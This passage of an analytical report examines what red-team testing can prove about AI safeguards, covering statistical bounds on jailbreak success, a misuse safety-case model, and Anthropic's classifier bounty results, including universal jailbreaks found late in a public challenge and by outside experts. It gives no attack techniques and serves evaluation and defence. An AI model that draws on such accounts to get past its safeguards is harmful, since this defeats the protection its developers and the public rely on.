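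The Teton Dam collapse shows how this could distort a judgment about engineers. If one new dam in 300 fails on first filling, the other 299 survive, and hardly anyone writes about them. An engineer who gave every new dam a 99% chance of surviving would be slightly too pessimistic. That one collapse is poor evidence that dam builders in general are overconfident, even if the engineers at Teton were.

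NIST's full list of encryption schemes and the image defences that Athalye and colleagues chose by a fixed rule both had high failure rates. Memory can't have produced these results, because the researchers counted every case on a list drawn up in advance and didn't rely on anyone to remember the cases. If the sceptic's view were right, the pattern should have disappeared in these two fields.

The choice of examples may explain at least part of the apparent overconfidence about weapons. The best-known cases, such as sonar and Patriot, became well known because something went wrong or because people argued about them. No comparable list exists of every defensive weapon with a forecast success rate, and compiling one would be difficult because so many of the forecasts and outcomes are secret. The evidence that forecasts tend to be too high is therefore much stronger for encryption and machine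 learning than for the military cases people cite most often.

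## What tests can support about an AI safeguard before use

Even if every attack on a safeguard fails in testing, the true success rate may still be above zero. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 0.3% per attempt, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 0.3%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately this bound.

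If testers make 1,000 independent attempts to defeat a safeguard and all of them fail, they still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate of about 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who also makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that an attacker making 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, the testers would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

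The upper bound is a cautious figure, not a best guess. Someone who thought every success rate equally likely before the test would afterwards put the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts at about 50%. The chance would be lower for someone with good reason to expect a low rate.

All these figures apply only to attempts of the kind tested, and only if the results are independent, which is doubtful when testers write many prompts as variations on a few themes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction, which is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If 1,000 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to roughly 294 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises to about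 1%.

### How far a clean result can change the odds

Kaur's paper concerns red teaming, in which people attack a system with its developer's permission to find its weaknesses. It defines an evaluation's "evidential ceiling" as the most that a single result, within a fixed testing budget, can change the odds that a model is too risky. The calculation compares two possible rates of harmful output, an unacceptable rate pᵤ and an acceptable rate pₛ. If all n trials are clean, the odds in favour of the unacceptable rate are multiplied by

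Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, the rate is constant, and the testers apply one fixed rule for what counts as harmful. A result near 1 means the test has barely changed the odds.

Kaur works through an example with AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose the unacceptable rate of harmful responses is 1% and the acceptable rate is half that. A clean result, with no harmful responses, then multiplies the odds that the model has the unacceptable rate by about 0.07. Someone who began with even odds would end with a 7% chance that it does. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result multiplies the odds by only 0.77, and the chance falls from 50% to 44%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass this test 59% of the time, so passing is weak evidence that a model's rate is lower than that.

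Testing for rarer harms takes many more trials. To cut the odds to a tenth, testers need 458 clean trials when the unacceptable rate is 1%, about 46,000 when it is 0.01%, and about 460,000 when it is 0.001%. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as a practical limit and concludes that developers worried about very rare harms should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

The starting odds matter too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, claimed that no machine-learning system for a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. A reader persuaded by this might start with odds of nine to one that a new safeguard has the unacceptable rate. After seeing the more informative of the two AdvBench results, that reader would still put the chance at 40%.

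Kaur finds that when harm is common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, by a factor of 1.4 at a harm rate of 1%. But at that rate, both results favour the safer hypothesis. A model that answers harmfully 1% of the time should do so about five times in 520 requests, so seeing only one harmful answer is mildly reassuring. The comparison doesn't mean that a clean test can outweigh a failure already found.

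Kaur counts a whole campaign of adaptive attacks as one trial, even if an expert makes 100 attempts, each guided by the one before. The strength of the evidence then depends on how differently the campaign would go against a safe model and an unsafe one. Suppose an expert team would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign would cut the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the team would succeed 85% of the time even against the safe model, a failed campaign would cut the odds by only a third.

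To estimate the 90%, a developer has to let the team attack a model it already knows to be unsafe. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well their testers did against them. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether an attack failed because the safeguard was strong or because the testers were weak.

### Turning red-team effort into a forecast of harm

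Even an accurate success rate does not show how much harm to expect, because that also depends on how many people try and how soon they give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could connect the success rate to expected harm. The developer wants to show that an AI assistant would not raise the expected harm from misuse above a chosen threshold. The example concerns novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

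Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represent what a malicious user would need to ask. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them. For each member of the team, the developer plots the time spent evading the safeguards against the number of requests answered. A second team estimates how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time whenever the first team would have been banned. Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the period tested.

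The next step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It treats the expected harm per year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. The safeguards affect only p(t). If a novice needs time r/Q to make r requests to an unprotected assistant, and the red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards would add time E(r), then the novice needs r/Q + E(r) to reach the same chance of success. The developer calculates R with the protected assistant, subtracts its value if the assistant did not exist, and compares the difference with the threshold.

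Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year make an attempt, and that anyone who works for ten weeks with an unprotected assistant has a 0.5% chance of success. If 40 of them last ten weeks, the expected number of successes is 0.2 a year, or one every five years. Now suppose the safeguards add ten weeks of work and only eight people last the full 20 weeks. The expected number falls to 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. But if the red team was slow and the safeguards add only two weeks, perhaps 32 people will last the 12 weeks needed, and the expected number is 0.16 a year. The error in the estimated effort would then eliminate most of the forecast benefit.

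The red team's times are measurements, but much of the rest of the safety case is judgement. Clymer and colleagues cite only "expert assessment" as evidence that the requests are representative and that the model's assumptions and its figures for attempts, damage and chances of success are cautious. Experts have misjudged such figures before, greatly overestimating how many novices would succeed in the Active Site trial. That error would make a safety case too pessimistic about the unprotected assistant, but an error about how long people persist could easily make the case too optimistic.

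The model also assumes that attempts are independent and that novices make the same requests, in the same order, with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but say a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. Independence is the most worrying assumption, because if one person publishes a working jailbreak, the time needed to evade the safeguards falls for everyone at once.

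Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden collapse, in which someone releases a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards completely. The risk takes three months to pass the threshold because novices still have a lot of work to do. The developer promises to respond within one month of identifying the problem, so it has up to two months to notice. The promise would be useless against a harm that someone could cause within days of getting the answers, and they leave that case open. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

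### Constitutional Classifiers before and after a public challenge

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the few AI safeguards with published results from before and after public exposure. The classifiers are separate models that check a user's request and the main model's reply, and are meant to block anything that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that other models generate from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

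In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype safeguard by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They offered participants up to $15,000 for one that worked on ten forbidden questions. They estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% range 3,242 to 7,417). No entry got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

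The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic built an improved version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic announced these results and invited the public to attack a protected model for a week in February 2025.

| | Private test of the prototype | Public challenge |
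|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | over 3,000 | about 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Participants who got detailed answers to all of them | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline |

Nobody answered all eight questions during the first five days. All four successes came on the last two.

The private test gave no reason to expect a better result than this. If each participant counts as one trial, no successes among 183 people gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the success rate per person. At that rate, 339 people would produce five or six universal jailbreaks. Someone who had thought every rate equally likely before the private test would then have given about a 65% chance of at least one universal jailbreak in the challenge. Both estimates are rough because the challenge covered only chemical weapons and probably tested a different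 version of the classifiers. Even so, it was overconfident to predict no universal jailbreaks in the next 3,700 hours because there had been none in the first 3,000.

When Anthropic opened the challenge, it said the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak, but that those that got through would take far more effort to find. This forecast held up, but it was so vague that it would have been hard to prove wrong.

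The challenge didn't measure performance in real use either, and Anthropic points out two ways it was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in real use it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

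The result also depends on what the test counts. While the challenge was running, the programmer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks because he thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose that focus because a novice needs reliable help with many steps and can't check the answers. But two of the four people who got detailed answers to all eight questions did so without a method that Anthropic considered universal or even borderline universal, and those two attacks worked just as well for someone who wants the information.

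A programming error caused another failure in the private test. It let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged the reply, so one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a jailbreak, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a forecast for the whole product has to account for such errors.

### Later versions

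*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the original design and its successors. The paper counts a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight harmful questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
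| Original, with separate checks of request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A cheap first check, then a fuller check of anything suspicious | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The newer designs look about twice as strong, but the counts are small. If the first two designs were equally vulnerable and every attempt were independent, the second would still outperform the first by at least this much about 25% of the time. The attempts weren't independent, which makes the evidence even weaker. The designs also protected different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the rewards for the third design.

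Results on how long it takes to find a vulnerability are mixed. In the original design, four attacks got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. The second design had one such attack, which took 100 hours to find. In the third, high-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, but none got the model to answer every question in detail similar to an unprotected model's.

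That last result held only for people in the bounty programme. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues say that experts outside it did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result would therefore have been a poor forecast of what experts could do. This is a problem for any safety case that relies on red-team members being more skilled than the average novice, because a novice may be able to use a jailbreak that an expert has found and shared.

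Cunningham and colleagues' final design had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities in their tests, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of testing. It also flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, an important improvement on the prototype, which was too strict to release. But 1,700 hours is less than half the effort that went into the 2025 public challenge.

### When several safeguards count as independent

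Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. As with missile interceptors, multiplying the classifiers' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if they fail independently. Otherwise, a developer has to test the second classifier on attacks that have already got past the first.

Cunningham and colleagues offer some evidence that two of their safeguards miss different attacks. One is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, and the other is a separate language model that reads the text. Together they did better than either alone, apparently because they pick up different signals. But the test was static, and an attacker who adapts would look for an attack that both miss.

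A cascade of two checks can stop more attacks when both checks miss the same ones. The first check uses little compute and sends only the conversations it flags to the second. The system blocks a conversation only if both checks flag it, so an attack gets through if either check misses it. If the first check catches 99% of attacks and the second would catch 95% on its own, the system stops about 94% when their misses are independent, and 95% when the second would have missed everything that the first misses. A developer who multiplied the two miss rates would forecast 99.95%.

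Some safeguards depend on others by design. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and the classifiers log those requests when they block them. An attack the classifiers don't recognise is therefore also less likely to lead to a ban. The example partly allows for this, because it adds time to a red-team member's score only when that person would have been banned.

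Differences in attackers' skill can make safeguards fail against the same people, even when the safeguards are as different as a chatbot's filter and a DNA supplier's customer checks. Suppose half of all attackers are beginners who have a 1% chance of getting past each of two safeguards, and half are experts who have a 50% chance. For any one attacker, the two safeguards fail independently. Each safeguard lets through 25.5% of attackers overall, and multiplying the two rates gives a forecast that 6.5% will get past both. The true figure is 12.5%, because the experts who beat the first safeguard are also likely to beat the second. A developer should therefore estimate success rates separately for each kind of attacker before multiplying them.

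### What Anthropic claimed for Fable 5

Developers' public claims still tend to describe test results. In June 2026, Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards on its model Fable 5 before its release. It said the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model already in use, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. The claim does not include a probability that the safeguards would hold, or a period over which they should.

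The same month, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to The Decoder, the ban followed a jailbreak and lasted two weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the requests involved, but the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

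Anthropic's claim could still be true, since a jailbreak can alarm a government without being universal. But the claim was little help in predicting what would happen after release. Because of the new filter, the safeguards that returned on 1 July also differed slightly from those that testers had attacked for thousands of hours.

Calculating how often attacks succeed in real use requires a count of real attacks and of those that got through, which a published jailbreak doesn't provide. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives success rates for prompt injection along with the number of attempts, and these could be compared with results from real use. But a developer can count only the attacks it notices, and it is most likely to miss those that get past its classifiers.

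## Ways of correcting the forecasts, and the evidence that they work

An organisation can correct a forecast before any real attack by training the people who make it, giving more weight to forecasters with a good record, starting from how similar defences turned out, or paying outsiders to attack the defence. There is some evidence for each method, though much of it comes from other fields, such as road building and world affairs. Any of them can make a forecast worse if people apply it carelessly.

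### Two minutes of training

Psychologists usually train forecasters by asking them questions, showing them how accurate their answers were, and testing them again later. The officials in Friedman's surveys were available for only one session, so he instead gave 689 of them, chosen at random, a short text to read before they started. Another 643 started without it. In the text, he explained that earlier participants had been overconfident, showed a graph of their errors, and pointed out that nearly all of them would have scored better by claiming less certainty. The officials spent an average of two minutes on it.

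In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman reports an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.274 for the trained officials and 0.291 for the others. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation and much too large to be due to chance. But both groups would have done better by answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. The training closed only about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained officials' score and that one.

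About 91% of the improvement came from claiming less certainty. The officials' average answer was 28 percentage points from 50% before the training and 23 points afterwards, and they became little better at telling true statements from false ones. This limits what the training can do for forecasts of defences, because it moves answers towards 50% rather than downwards. Someone who would have forecast a 95% success rate might say 85%, but someone who would have said 20% might say 27%, even if the defence stops only 10% of attacks.

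Friedman tested the officials immediately after they read the text, so his experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts. He cites the Good Judgment Project, which found that a one-hour online course improved participants' forecasts and that some kinds of training had lasting benefits.

This kind of training costs almost nothing. The main danger is giving it to people who don't need it. The Canadian intelligence analysts whose forecasts were underconfident would probably have done worse if they had been told to claim less certainty, so an organisation should score its own past forecasts before it trains anyone.

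### Giving better forecasters more weight

Cooke's model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Researchers can't easily check whether this improves the final forecast, because analysts usually consult a panel about things that nobody can observe soon. They therefore use some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to see how well the weighted panel predicts.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, the weighted panel outscored a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur about one time in a thousand.

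The score combines calibration with informativeness, and the weighted panels scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative as the simple averages. Their calibration scores were only about 75% as high. Weighting therefore gave narrower ranges but somewhat worse calibration, which is a questionable trade-off for anyone mainly worried about overprecision. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, since the calibration scores of individual experts on one panel often differ by a factor of thousands. But in a study with ten test questions, only two were left for checking the result, too few to show much about whether ranges are too narrow.

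Earlier checks gave weaker support. Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights, and had the panel predict the answer to the removed question. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

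Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is unfair to weighting, using the example of a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another puts it at 20%, so they deserve equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert seems to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second. The panel then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. If the analyst leaves out a head instead, the panel gives the missing head the same 32% chance.

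This objection is sound, though it doesn't show how much the bias affected the real studies. Cooke also invented the model he is defending. Eggstaff and colleagues did a larger analysis, trying every possible division of the test questions in 62 earlier studies, and their results also favoured weighting. The weighted panel's middle estimate was closer to the truth than the simple average's in 74% of their comparisons.

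Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can make a panel's forecast overconfident, even if every expert gets equal weight. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a defence will stop between 10% and 20% of attacks, and another is 90% sure that it will stop between 80% and 90%. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 45% to 55%, a narrow range that both experts think is very unlikely to be right. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a range from just over 10% to just under 90%, which reflects their disagreement. Colson and Cooke report that panels combined by averaging the ends of ranges failed a standard test of calibration in 18 of the 33 studies.

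Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call Cooke's method "fairly demanding". The analyst has to find questions from the right field whose answers the experts don't know. For AI safeguards, one source would be finished but unpublished re-tests of other defences. The effort seems worthwhile, because confidence is a poor guide to whom to trust. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate.

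### Starting from a reference class

A forecaster can also start from the success rate of similar past defences and adjust it as test results for the new one come in. A convenient tool for this is the beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible success rate is. The two numbers that define the curve work like counts of successes and failures the forecaster has already seen. Beta(2,3), for example, represents two successes and three failures, or a belief that similar defences succeeded about 40% of the time.

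Suppose a new defence then stops 19 of 20 test attacks. A forecast based only on the test would be 95%. Adding these results gives 21 successes and 4 failures, so the estimate becomes 21/25, or 84%. If the attacks were static, the forecaster may count each test as only a quarter of a realistic one. The 20 tests then add 4.75 successes and 0.25 failures, and the estimate is 6.75/10, or about 68%.

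In general, if the starting numbers are a and b, the defence succeeds in s of n tests, and each test has weight w, the estimate is

(a + ws) / (a + b + wn)

The starting numbers and the weight are both judgements, and the table shows how much they affect the estimates. All the estimates use the same result of 19 successes in 20 tests.

| Starting belief | Full weight for each test | Quarter weight |
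|---|---|---|
| 40%, worth five tests: Beta(2,3) | 84% | 68% |
| 40%, worth one test: Beta(0.4,0.6) | 92% | 86% |
| 80%, worth five tests: Beta(4,1) | 92% | 88% |

The second row applies to a class in which most defences either work very well or fail almost completely. The average is still 40%, but a good test result is a strong sign that the new defence is one of those that work.

Giving static tests a lower weight has a serious weakness, because a developer can offset the lower weight by running more of them. With 1,900 successes in 2,000 static tests, the estimate in the first row rises to 94% even at a quarter weight. The calculation treats static tests as a small sample of real attacks, but they are a sample of something else. A forecaster could instead set a limit, for example by counting all static tests together as no more than five realistic ones, however many the developer runs.

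The best evidence that reference classes improve forecasts comes from large construction projects. Planners look up how far similar projects went over budget and raise their own estimate accordingly. The British government has required this for its larger projects since 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 transport projects approved after the change with an official review of 50 earlier public projects. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. The new budgets were meant to be enough half of the time, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. In the United States, where planners used computer simulations instead, budgets meant to be enough 70% of the time were enough for only 53% of 68 projects.

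The British improvement is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. The earlier review covered large public procurement in general, not just transport, and Park left out cancelled projects and cost increases before the design was complete. The method largely removed the bias in the average forecast, but individual forecasts remained very uncertain, with projects ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over.

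*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviewed 61 articles and found generally favourable but mixed results. One researcher followed a Danish project costing billions of kroner and concluded that the method had not improved the estimates. In Iceland, the road authority's forecasts were already accurate enough to need little correction. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that reference class forecasting predicted both cost and time more accurately than two common methods, but only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

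Forecasters who use past cases as a guide usually have to choose between a small set of very similar cases and a larger set with little in common. For example, someone forecasting how well a new defence against prompt injection will work could use the defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested. These are a close match, but there were only twelve, and some were designed to stop jailbreaks instead.

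Who chooses the reference class also matters, since a seller could pick one full of successes. Bent Flyvbjerg, who brought the method into planning, thought it would help little where planners understate costs on purpose. Kahneman thought it would still work if independent agencies checked the forecasts. Park sides with Kahneman, but also mentions the concern that planners who expect a correction might submit even more optimistic estimates.

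### Tests by people who did not build the defence

Training forecasters, weighting their judgements and using reference classes can improve a forecast without revealing anything new about the defence. Before a buyer commits, independent testers can find flaws in the defence that its developers missed.

NIST's public competition for post-quantum cryptography is the strongest example of testing defenses before committing to them. Outside researchers broke 21 submissions before NIST made its first selection, and they broke Rainbow and SIKE while NIST could still easily drop them. By contrast, the United States ran more than half of the intercept tests of its Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system after nominally deploying it, so those tests could only reveal failures in equipment the government had already bought.

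In 2016 the Pentagon's testing office, which is separate from the agency that develops missile defences, declined to put a figure on the performance of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system. Its caution fits the test record better than other officials' confidence. One system that has never faced a real attack can't show whether such offices are usually right, but an office that doesn't depend on a programme's success can at least admit when the system's performance is unknown.

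Government testers developed new attacks against one AI agent and exposed weaknesses that an existing public test set had mostly missed. Public challenges have also exposed weaknesses that private tests missed, though the results depend heavily on how long the challenge lasts. All the successful attacks in Anthropic's 2025 challenge came in its last two days, so a five-day challenge would have made the classifiers look unbeaten.

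The size of a prize also matters, because if no one claims it, the organiser has learned mainly that the defence resists attacks that cost less than the prize. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in its private test of the classifiers, whereas the AI model that found the weakness in the signature scheme HAWK used about $100,000 of computing. Few people would spend that much for a chance of winning $15,000, but a criminal or a government with more to gain might.

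Independent testers also have an interest in the result, since a security company that finds serious flaws can expect more business. This does less harm than a developer's bias because other people can check a published attack by repeating it, but they have no such check on a claim that no attack exists. A buyer therefore needs to know much more about the testers when they report that a defence held than when they show how to break it.

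Buyers could get more from these tests by asking developers to forecast the results beforehand. After a few dozen tests, they could use the record to judge how far to trust each developer's forecasts, and as a reference class for new developers.

### When the corrected forecast is too low

A forecast that is too low can lead people to reject a defence worth having. The clearest evidence of this kind of mistake comes from dams. In *Is there a net economic loss from employing reference class forecasting*, Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022) examined 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Reference-class forecasts would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also good projects whose benefits were worth more than the losses avoided. Most of the error in the projects' estimated value came from misjudging the benefits, so correcting only the costs would have left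 the larger error in place.

*A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) found that 75% of the projects in its sample did better than expected. It put the gains from these projects at $11.3 billion and the losses from the other 25% at $2.3 billion. Both studies included only projects that the World Bank had approved, and the ones it turned down may have been worse. Defences, unlike dams, also face opponents trying to defeat them, so their balance of gains and losses could be less favourable.

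Overcorrection is especially likely when several people adjust the same forecast. Suppose a developer's forecasts averaged 90% and the outcomes 60%, so a buyer subtracts 30 percentage points from each new forecast. If the developer then goes through training and gives honest forecasts of 65%, the buyer will reduce them to 35%. The buyer should find out which corrections the developer has already made and keep comparing new forecasts with outcomes.

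An error in a forecast matters when it changes the decision. Suppose attacks would cost a company $10 million a year, and a filter costs $3 million a year. The filter is worth buying if it prevents more than 30% of the losses, so the company would buy it whether the forecast is 95% or 68%. But if a very cautious adviser cuts the forecast to 20%, the company will turn the filter down. If the filter would have prevented 60% of the losses, the company is $3 million a year worse off without it.

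The third brake light had an even wider margin. It prevented 4.3% of rear impacts and saved about three times what it cost, so it would have paid for itself by preventing about 1.4%. Regulators could have divided their 33% forecast by 20 and still been right to require the light.

The margin can be much narrower when people take on a new risk because they trust a defence. Suppose the same company already has the filter and is considering letting an AI agent make payments. This would earn $2 million a year but, without the filter, would add $10 million a year in losses from attacks. It is worth doing only if the filter prevents more than 80% of those losses. With a forecast of 95%, the company would go ahead and expect to gain $1.5 million a year. If the true figure is 68%, it will lose $1.2 million a year.
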